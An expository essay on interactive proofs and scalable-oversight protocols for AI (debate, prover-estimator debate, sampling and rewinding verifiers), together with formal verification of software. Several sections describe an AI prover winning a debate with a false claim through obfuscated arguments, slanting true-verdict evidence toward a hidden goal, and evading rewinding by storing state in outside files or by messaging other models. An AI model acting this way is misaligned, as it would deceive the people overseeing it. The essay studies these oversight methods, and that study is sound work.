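In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the Fiat–Shamir method can fail even with a good hash function. They attacked a protocol descended from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's, in which the prover claims that a program produced a certain output. The hash output is supposed to be unrelated to that claim, but their program calculates the hash function as part of its own work. A prover can therefore arrange for the right "random" number, which, as with sum-check, is enough to get a false claim accepted.

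The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the result exciting in theory but the circumstances "highly contrived", and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Cryptographers had known of stranger failures for decades. But the attack rules out a general guarantee that the method is safe for every program, so anyone who vouches for these systems has to consider which programs people will be able to run.

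A more ordinary mistake turned up in 2026, when the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed parts of Miden, a system that runs programs and proves that it ran them correctly. The Miden team had commissioned the review before launch. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that the code used a value supplied by the prover without checking it properly. A dishonest prover could have forged the digital signatures that authorise payments and stolen money from account holders. This would have worked even if the underlying proof method had no flaw, because the proof would have correctly shown that the program ran, but the program would have accepted a forged signature.

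The auditors also modelled Miden in Lean and produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of its core library were correct. A formal proof can complement a succinct argument, which shows that a program ran, by showing that the program does what its specification requires.

### Is a tiny chance of error good enough for mathematics?

Engineers accept small error probabilities all the time, but mathematicians generally refuse to publish a theorem on such evidence. The philosopher Don Fallis asked whether they have a good reason, using a test by Michael Rabin for whether a number n is prime. The tester picks numbers smaller than n at random and does a short calculation with each. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers are witnesses, meaning that the calculation proves n composite. If n is prime, there are none. A composite number therefore survives ten random picks with probability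 at most

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, compared Rabin's test with dividing n by every number up to its square root, which mathematicians accept as a proof. For a 20-digit prime, this could take 10 billion divisions, and a mistake in any of them might hide a factor. Rabin's test with 50 picks needs 50 short calculations, and the probability that a composite number passes them all is less than one in 10³⁰. So in practice the random test can be more reliable than the proof.

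Fallis found none of the other reasons mathematicians might give for rejecting probabilistic proofs satisfying. Deductive proofs don't give certainty either, and their mistakes can stay hidden for years, as Kempe's did for eleven. They don't always give understanding, since a proof that is a long list of failed divisions explains very little. Mathematicians may particularly dislike being wrong through bad luck rather than by mistake, but Fallis could not see why that should be worse than being wrong more often through carelessness. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he was inclined to think that results with such proofs should be publishable in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

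Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepted Fallis's points about reliability but thought he had overlooked what readers need. A proof is transferable if a competent expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Rabin's test is not transferable, because even if the author publishes the numbers and the calculations, the reader can't tell whether the numbers were chosen at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may be non-witnesses, so a dishonest author could collect a hundred non-witnesses and present them as random picks. Agreeing in advance to take the numbers from the digits of π would not help, because the author could then search for a composite number that passes with those digits.

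The computer scientist Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers can choose their own numbers. On this view, the paper's mathematical content is the claim and a method for checking it, not a record of what the author did. Readers of ordinary proofs also supply steps of their own. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. Easwaran had anticipated part of this reply, and argued that readers who rerun the test get new evidence instead of the author's proof. That is true, but it matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the number is prime. Jackson seems right that readers who run the test need not trust the author, but Easwaran's objection still applies to those who only read a report of it.

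A PCP has an advantage over a record of Rabin's test, because the author publishes a fixed text and each reader checks it with fresh coin tosses. A reader who wanted to eliminate luck could even run every possible test. By the soundness property, a false claim fails at least some of the tests, so if every test passed, the claim must be true and the reader would have a deductive proof.

Another objection is that probabilistic proofs may not give knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets has excellent reason to think it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that the person knows this before the draw. Hamami (2022), in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, uses such examples to argue against probabilistic proofs. If the comparison holds, someone who has run Rabin's test may say that n is almost certainly prime, but should not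 say "I know", which on J. L. Austin's account would be a promise. But Easwaran points out that the ticket holder would have the same evidence even if the ticket were going to win, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed Rabin's test.

Easwaran meant to describe what mathematicians accept, not to claim that they must keep their rule. He acknowledged that they could learn more if they allowed evidence that readers can reproduce but not check from the text alone. The rule also has exceptions. As D'Alessandro discusses in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, mathematicians accept some proofs with mistakes that experts could easily repair. In practice, someone vouching for a result should publish the method and the exact claim, so that others can repeat the test, and give the error probability as part of what they promise.

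Mathematicians can now test whether a number is prime without relying on luck. Rabin had adapted his test from one by Gary Miller, who showed in 1976 that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number has a small witness. For a 300-digit number, trying fewer than a million candidates in order is enough. Alpöge's release proves the hypothesis, so Miller's test now gives a deductive proof that a number is prime. But anyone who uses it relies on a 17-million-line proof that nobody has surveyed. A mathematician can read the proof of Rabin's theorem about witnesses in an afternoon.

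## Can these protocols check an AI's judgement as well as its computations?

Suppose an AI model reads a contract of 1,024 clauses and reports how many an experienced lawyer would call unfair. Counting the unfair clauses is an ordinary computation, but deciding which clauses are unfair depends on the lawyer's opinion, which nobody has a formula for. Complexity theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that people can consult but whose workings they cannot inspect. A protocol can then try to check that the model's total agrees with what the lawyer would have said about each clause, but it cannot check whether the lawyer's opinions are right.

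### Why algebra fails with a human judge

To finish the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random numbers such as 10 and 7. Suppose the lawyer's opinion of a clause depends only on two yes-or-no facts about it, x and y. Write 1 for "unfair" and 0 for "fair", and let a, b, c and d be the lawyer's answers when (x, y) is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only one polynomial matches all four answers without using an exponent above 1, and its value at (10, 7) is

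54a − 63b − 60c + 70d.

All four answers affect this value, so the verifier can't calculate it without asking the lawyer about every possible case. With 20 facts instead of two, there are over a million cases, and the protocol saves no work. The lawyer can't supply the value directly either, because no clause has 10 for x.

A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every machine involved can query any given oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because when the oracle's answers are random, a computer with limited memory can settle some questions that have no interactive proof.

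Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no efficient interactive proof works for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, if the question is whether the number of unfair clauses is odd, one false answer changes the result. If the lawyer's opinions follow no pattern, a verifier who checks 100 clauses has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false answer.

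The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, concludes that, as a rule of thumb, an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A protocol can ask people questions, but it can't express their judgement as a polynomial. The exceptions include claims that are formal theorems or the outputs of ordinary programs, which a kernel or a sum-check verifier can check without human judgement.

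### Two provers with opposing claims

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover, who argues against the first. They called this debate. Suppose that A says 12 of the 1,024 clauses are unfair and B says 13. They can settle the matter like this:

1. Each says how many unfair clauses are in the first half of the contract and how many in the second.
2. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one half. The verifier picks a half on which they disagree.
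3. They divide that half in the same way and continue. After ten halvings they disagree about a single clause.
4. The lawyer reads the clause, and whoever described it wrongly loses.

If the true number is 12 and A has answered honestly throughout, A is right about every clause, so B must be wrong about the last one. The lawyer reads one clause instead of 1,024. The argument relativizes because the lawyer only has to consider a real clause, and how the lawyer forms an opinion makes no difference.

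Irving and his colleagues proved that two competing provers let a weak verifier settle any question in PSPACE, and that this result relativizes, meaning it still holds when the provers and verifier can all query the same oracle. The proof is short because any such question can be expressed as a game, which the provers, A and B, play out. A can force a win if the claim is true, and B can if it is false. The verifier looks only at the finished game, in which every move is a 0 or a 1, so the oracle can answer any question the verifier asks it.

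The method depends on one of the provers being truthful. If 40 clauses are unfair, A and B are both wrong, but one of them still wins when the lawyer reads the last clause. Chen and colleagues add that the two models need equal abilities and a proper incentive to oppose each other. Rewarding the winner is supposed to provide that incentive, since a model facing a false claim then does best by exposing it. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his colleagues acknowledged might not always be true. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that people most need such methods when they don't know whether they can trust any AI model.

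The 2018 theorem also assumes that the provers have unlimited computing power. An honest prover might have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ continuations to find the right move in a game of 100 moves. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the provers.

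*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate that allows for judges who answer the same question differently on different occasions. The task is a long computation that writes one bit at a time and sometimes consults the judge. At each step, prover A states the probability that the next bit is 1. The two provers then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to set the bit to 1 with that probability. Prover B can stop the debate at any step and dispute A's figure. The verifier then samples that step many times and rules against A if the figure is too far off.

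The number of samples does not depend on the length of the computation, but it is enormous. The protocol prescribes

192d² log 100

samples, where d is 150K rounded up, and K limits how strongly small changes in the judge's probabilities can affect the final result. Even if K is 1, the judge has to answer one question at least 19 million times. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires. But the verifier has to detect errors of about 1 in 600, and even a rough estimate of a probability to that accuracy can take some 90,000 answers.

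### Flaws that neither side can find

In the contract example, an honest prover can always say which half contains the other prover's mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what happens when an honest prover can't do this, a problem researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. B runs Rabin's test and finds that it is composite, but cannot factor it. A argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. B knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one, because anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. So B has to guess each time the range is halved. After about 1,000 halvings a single number is left, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and A wins with a false claim. A judge who understood Rabin's test could accept it as a counterargument,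 but most questions have no such test.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. If exactly one of 1,000 smaller claims is false, the estimator can call each 99.9 per cent likely and still reject the conclusion. To keep the dispute going, the prover has to choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

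*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. The sketch relies on the new protocol to avoid obfuscated arguments. It also states the protocol's assumption that the result is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change it much. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right is not stable, so the theorem does not help an honest prover that has only such an argument.

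AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists more conditions. The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. Most real tasks also contain at least one unstable point, since misunderstanding the question at the start can ruin everything that follows. Several independent pieces of evidence can make a conclusion more stable, though an AI may offer many pieces that look independent but come from the same source.

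Human error is a problem for every version. The safety case sketch assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. AISI points out that judges' biases tend to be similar, so adding more judges does not average them out. A debate can reach the outcome its rules call for and still reproduce a mistake that most people make.

### One prover and a sample of its answers

In a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues returned to a single prover. No protocol can cover every computation that consults an oracle, so they restricted the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the judge's answers never changes the result. The definition accounts for the effect of changed answers on later questions.

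For example, a company might reject any contract in which more than 10 per cent of the clauses are unfair. Suppose every contract it receives has either fewer than 5 per cent unfair clauses or more than 15 per cent. Then a prover who wants to reverse the decision has to misreport more than 5 per cent of the lawyer's answers, and a random sample is likely to include a false one.

The simplest of their protocols combines this idea with the hashing method that Joe Kilian introduced in 1992:

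1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the judge and every answer. It hashes the record and sends the verifier the final fingerprint.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a record with this fingerprint, and that the computation produces the claimed result from the answers in the record.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε places at random, and the prover reveals the questions and answers recorded there.
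4. The verifier puts those questions to the judge and rejects if any answer differs.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. A sample of 2/ε answers misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues also allow for the cryptography and prove a soundness error of at most 1/2 for each run. If ε is 5 per cent, each run takes 40 judgements. Twenty runs take 800 judgements and bring the error below one in a million. That saves little on a contract of 1,024 clauses, but a contract of a million clauses would need the same 800 judgements.

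This protocol assumes that the prover cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. If the questions to the judge do not depend on one another, the number of judgements is again proportional to 1/ε. If they come in several rounds, with later questions depending on earlier answers, the number also grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The prover must then send a checksum of each round's answers before it sees where the verifier looks, because otherwise it could choose among many slightly different records afterwards. The verifier's computer has much more to do here, because its work grows with the total number of questions even though the judge's does not.

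Their last protocol needs only one query, even if the computation isn't robust, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random number, evaluates both polynomials at that number with the prover's help, and asks the oracle whether they match. A person can't answer that query, for the same reason the lawyer couldn't handle the point (10, 7). Someone could prepare a database to answer it, so the protocol may be useful for checking an AI's research in a large collection of documents.

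Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This suggestion doesn't help with decisions that depend on a single fact. If the company wants to know whether *every* clause is acceptable, changing one answer in 1,024 can reverse the result. If it asks three lawyers about each clause and goes by the majority, changing two answers in 3,072 can reverse the result, an even smaller share. Extra opinions protect against random mistakes, but a dishonest prover chooses which answers to misreport. These theorems don't cover decisions that one fatal clause or one dangerous drug interaction ought to reverse, unless someone can restructure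 the decision.

The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation, including when to consult the judge. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that people do not know how to do.

### Rewinding the AI

An AI model differs from most provers in cryptography because the person checking it may control the computer it runs on. That person can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first. Guan and colleagues built a protocol that relies on this.

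The prover again records the whole computation, including the judge's answers, but encodes the record so that a false one contains errors almost everywhere, as in a PCP. It keeps the encoded record instead of sending or hashing it. To read each place in the record, the verifier restores the prover to its state when the record was complete and asks for that place alone. The prover cannot base a reply on the verifier's other questions, because it never sees them. Its replies therefore amount to a fixed text, which a PCP requires and the verifier would otherwise have to enforce.

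The verifier checks that the record is consistent and leads to the claimed result. It then asks the judge (ln 6)/ε of the recorded questions, chosen at random. Guan and colleagues prove that the verifier accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover's computing power. With ε at 5 per cent, one run takes 36 judgements. Thirteen runs take 468 judgements and reduce that probability to below one in a million.

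The table shows how many judgements each protocol needs for a soundness error of 1 in 2^σ. At σ = 20, the error is about one in a million.

| Protocol | Condition | Judgements | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, independent questions | ε-robust | proportional to σ/ε | any prover |
| Chen and colleagues, questions in d rounds | ε-robust | roughly proportional to dσ/ε | any prover |
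| Chen and colleagues, with hashing | ε-robust | 2σ/ε | provers that cannot break the cryptography |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | low-degree oracle | 1 | provers that cannot break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | ε-robust for the input in question | about 1.1σ/ε | any prover that the verifier can fully rewind |

Rewinding also reduces the other work. The verifier's computer reads the description of the computation once, then does little work for each new input, and an honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues count as an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture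 about how slow some searches must be.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything that the verifier does not rewind. A model that can write to an outside file, or send a message to another model, could keep a record of the earlier questions. So anyone who vouches for a result checked this way also has to vouch that the computer was isolated.

The theorem requires robustness only for the input in question, whereas Chen and colleagues require it for every input. The theorem therefore covers more cases, but the verifier has to know that the particular contract is not close to the 10 per cent limit. Finding that out may require many of the judgements the protocol was supposed to save.

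### When the person checking makes mistakes

In debate and in the single-prover protocols, the judge's answers define what is correct, and a computer does the checking. When a person questions a chatbot, however, the person is the verifier and can make a mistake in any check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this situation. The person asks for details and checks them one at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If the person runs out of time first, the claim counts as rejected.

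Their analysis requires limits on how often a check in each round passes although the claim is false, and on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Given these limits, they prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model says. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

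One example is a test for whether a table of numbers is the product of two others. The person multiplies by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. If the person never makes a mistake, a wrong product passes ten tests with probability at most 1 in 1,024. If the person gets 5 per cent of the tests wrong, and in the worst case every mistake favours the claim, a wrong product passes each test with probability up to 0.55, and all ten up to about 1 time in 400. Mistakes affect correct products much more. A correct product passes all ten tests only if the person makes no mistakes, which happens only about 60 per cent of the time. If the model also gives an inadequate answer 2 per cent of the time, the chance of passing falls to 49 per cent. Adding tests would catch more wrong products but reject even more correct ones.

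With weaker checks, a small human error rate can remove the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference organiser who checks a schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule violates only one, a random check finds the violation with probability 1/200. An organiser who gets 1 check in 100 wrong might make all of those mistakes on the violated requirement, so the checks might never expose it. The organiser would do better to check all 200 requirements, ideally twice.

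Each application needs its own values for the two limits, and the limit on false passes has to hold after any conversation the model might steer the person into. When the requirements are chosen at random, this follows from the design. But how often a tired person misreads an entry is an empirical question, and anyone who claims a particular soundness error is also vouching for an estimate of that rate.

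### A correct verdict with slanted evidence

A protocol that leads to the right verdict may still leave the verifier with a distorted view of other matters. A model can usually support a true claim in many ways, choosing which facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. Holland and colleagues study a model that uses this freedom to pursue a goal of its own while still winning the debate.

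In this version of doubly-efficient debate, A's probabilities need only be accurate to within a tolerance. A can therefore shift each of them slightly, in a direction that depends on something outside the question, such as whether A wants the company to choose a particular supplier. Every statement stays within the rules, and A still wins with a true claim. But the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shifts' size, so small shifts can add up to a strong signal over a long debate.

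As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the other prover look for persistent deviations over several rounds instead of judging each round separately. This makes more work for the verifier and limits only the kind of bias they studied. Their calculation does not measure how the transcript could still influence readers through emphasis or order. Someone who vouches for the verdict of such a debate has no grounds to vouch for what the transcript suggests about anything else.

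### Experiments with judges

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier used six pixels of a handwritten digit to determine whether it showed, for example, a 5. It was correct for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel selections. The computation ran the classifier on many selections from one image and took the majority answer. As the number of selections rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 answers, with a soundness error of 1 in 2⁴⁰. For the larger computations, proving the result took about 60 times as long as running the computation.

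The test confirms that the verifier's workload stays small, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images with a clear majority, and they could calculate the robustness exactly because they had all the classifier's answers. They point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, from about as many random selections. Their method becomes worthwhile when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority. This test included neither.

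Zhang and colleagues used language models as both prover and verifier on difficult questions from the benchmarks GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For some pairs of models, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not. When the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected most of its attempts. No people took part, so the results do not show how often a human verifier would make mistakes.

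The best evidence about human judges comes from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters can see the text but the judge cannot. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated two possible answers. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, used only model judges but also covered mathematics, coding and other subjects. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

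In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, the debaters were people. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after listening to a single adviser. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out such evidence, so debate seems to help. But even at the best of these accuracy rates, the judge is wrong about one time in eight, while the theorems assume a judge who reliably settles the last step.

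Evidence against that assumption had already appeared in 2020, when William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and combining those opinions gave unreliable verdicts. A person who sees only one clause of a contract may misjudge it for lack of context, even if the debate has correctly identified that clause as the one that matters.

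The 2018 paper on debate included an experiment with handwritten digits, which Guan and colleagues adapted for their own. In the original experiment, two AI agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that received only those pixels. With six pixels, the classifier was 59.4 per cent accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent accurate when the agents chose them in a debate. One agent always argued for the correct digit, so the experiment did not test what happens when neither side is truthful.

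## Where do AI decisions differ from theorems?

Protocols for overseeing AI models end by asking a judge whose answer counts as correct. For some decisions, nobody is in that position. Suppose that a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it within the hour: Ruth, who is 75, and Daniel, who is 40. An AI model recommends Daniel and gives these estimates:

| | Ruth | Daniel |
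|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with the bed | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of surviving without it | 20% | 70% |
| Further years of life, if the patient survives | 10 | 40 |

People who wanted to rely on a theorem could ask for an exact claim, a certificate, a checker and time to run the check again. "Daniel should get the bed" is not yet an exact claim. But suppose the hospital's rule is to gain as many years of life as possible. The bed adds 30 percentage points to Ruth's chance of survival and 20 to Daniel's, so the expected gains are

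0.3 × 10 = 3 years for Ruth, and 0.2 × 40 = 8 years for Daniel.

The claim is now that 8 is more than 3. The six estimates serve as a certificate, and anyone with a calculator can check the sums in a minute. The difficulties are in the rule and the estimates.

### No exact statement of a good decision

A doctor who wants the bed to do as much good as possible must still decide whether a year of severe disability counts as a full year, and whether to consider patients who may arrive tonight. Until someone answers questions like these, there is no exact claim to check.

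Mathematicians have the same problem when they write formal statements, and sometimes get them wrong. They test a definition on cases where they already know the answer, for example by confirming that 3 is prime. A hospital can test a rule the same way. Suppose the proposed rule gives the bed to whoever is more likely to survive in it. A patient whose chance of survival is 99 per cent with the bed and 98 per cent without it would then take priority over Ruth, though the bed would barely help that patient. Most people would reject this result and look for a better rule.

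AI decisions are therefore less fully specified than theorems, which is a large difference but one of degree. The zeta function has a standard definition that thousands of people have used, while a rule for allocating beds has to cover situations nobody has thought of.

### Values on which people differ

More careful drafting would not end every disagreement. If the hospital's rule is to save the most lives, regardless of age, Ruth gets the bed because the bed adds more to her chance of survival. She also gets it if the rule favours whoever is more likely to die without it. Two doctors can accept every number in the table and understand all these rules, yet still disagree about which rule to use.

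Mathematicians disagree about foundations too, and some avoid the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. But they agree on which proofs use it, and each can choose to work only with theorems they accept. Deciding which patient gets the only bed seems to differ in kind. Doctors can't each follow their own rule, so someone has to choose one for everybody, and no proof checker can confirm that it was the right one.

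The hospital can still adopt a rule before any patient arrives, just as Mathlib contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. A check can then confirm that the recommendation follows the rule, which prevents staff from changing the rule to favour a particular patient. Choosing the rule remains a social problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann asks for ways to let the people affected deliberate about acceptable risks, and for methods of combining their preferences when some are unknown.

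### Premises that no derivation supplies

The calculation proves only that if the estimates are right and the hospital wants to gain the most years, Daniel should get the bed. Hiroki Fukui's theorem about magic squares was also conditional, but someone may one day prove the missing assumption. Daniel's chance of surviving without the bed is an estimate that nobody can derive from axioms. If it is 83 per cent instead of 70, the bed gains him 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 years, which is less than Ruth's 3, so the recommendation reverses.

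Evidence can support an estimate like this. If the model gave 1,000 earlier patients a 70 per cent chance, about 700 of them should have survived, and a count far outside 670 to 730 would be a reason to doubt the model. But the hospital only learns how patients fare without a bed from those who didn't get one. Doctors may have passed over those patients because they looked strong, and their survival rate would then be too optimistic for Daniel. The model could also be accurate for the thousand patients as a group but wrong about him.

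Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that computer-assisted proofs also have empirical premises, because they depend on the computer working correctly. Those premises are about the checking equipment, which people test every day on other problems. The premises about Daniel are part of the claim itself, so better equipment would not make them more certain.

### An answer without a proof

Many models would give the doctor only a name or a score. Anyone with a copy of the model could repeat its calculation, but a record of what might be billions of multiplications would not be an argument for choosing Daniel. A language model could also write out its reasons, which might help the doctor notice something. But it can usually write plausible reasons for either choice, and the ones it writes may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

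With a certificate, it doesn't matter how anyone found the answer. Designers can use this by having the model produce only the six estimates and having a short, readable program apply the rule. The opaque part of the decision is then smaller, so the difference between AI decisions and theorems is partly one of degree. The estimates still have no proof, and the doctor can judge them only by the model's past record and by what is known about the patients.

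### Decisions that cannot wait

It took nine years for anyone to find a counterexample to Vladimir Voevodsky's false result, but mathematicians could then revise whatever depended on it. When a bug turns up in a kernel, people can recheck every stored proof. If someone finds a fault in the hospital's model next year, it will be too late to help the patients. The outcome may not reveal a mistake either, because if Daniel lives and Ruth dies, nobody learns what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

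The shortage of time is a difference of degree. The hospital can test the model on old cases months in advance, and many other decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, can wait for a second opinion. A harder problem is that the doctor has no neutral option. A verifier can reject a proof and leave the theorem unproved, but if the doctor rejects the recommendation, both patients still need the bed, and leaving it empty would be worse than giving it to either of them. So the doctor needs to know whether following the model is better than deciding without it, which is a lower standard than proof but can still be hard to establish.

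### Software with a proof

Computer programs fall between theorems and AI decisions. They run on physical machines and affect people's lives, but some of their requirements are easy to state exactly. For a long time, proofs about programs took too much work to be practical for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

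In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs fill 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements covering every input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude then wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program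 of 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, including one for a flaw in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input within the size limit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). A library can meet this standard and still return wrong answers, and an application may use the library in ways that none of the tests do. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, while most laptops and phones use other processors.

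The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat, since the seL4 proof shows that the code follows a detailed specification of what it should do. But Claude also proved a similar result, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published standard. Even if the comparison is imperfect, a task that once took a specialist team years is now practical for ordinary software.

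Another verified compression program, lean-zip, shows where faults can remain. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The agents therefore also needed proofs about the compression format.

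The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked the program without knowing that it was verified. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. The first was in the unverified code that reads ZIP file headers. If a 156-byte file's header gave a size of several exabytes, the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

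The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. Its arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes became

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to write far more. Better proofs about lean-zip could have prevented the first bug but not the second, because the proofs assumed the runtime worked. Still, listing what the proofs left out could have identified the locations of both bugs beforehand.

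### Proving which model ran

Running an AI model is an ordinary computation, so in principle a succinct argument, the kind of short cryptographic proof that blockchains use, can show that it was done correctly. Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's model publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With each recommendation, the company sends a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced that answer from the two patients' records. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights, which the company may want to keep secret.

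The proof would stop the company from getting approval for one model and then secretly running a cheaper one. Regulators need this assurance because a test of one model is no evidence about another. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, since people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are using. She thinks that zero-knowledge proofs and related methods can help, but that they need further work before they suit this scale and purpose.

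Such a proof would show the doctor exactly which computation took place, but not that the model is good at medicine. It would be equally valid if the survival estimates were far too high or if someone had entered Ruth's age as 95. The doctor would still have to decide whether to rely on the answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. People or other programs can audit this guarantee.

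Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing cannot give enough assurance. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had better theories.

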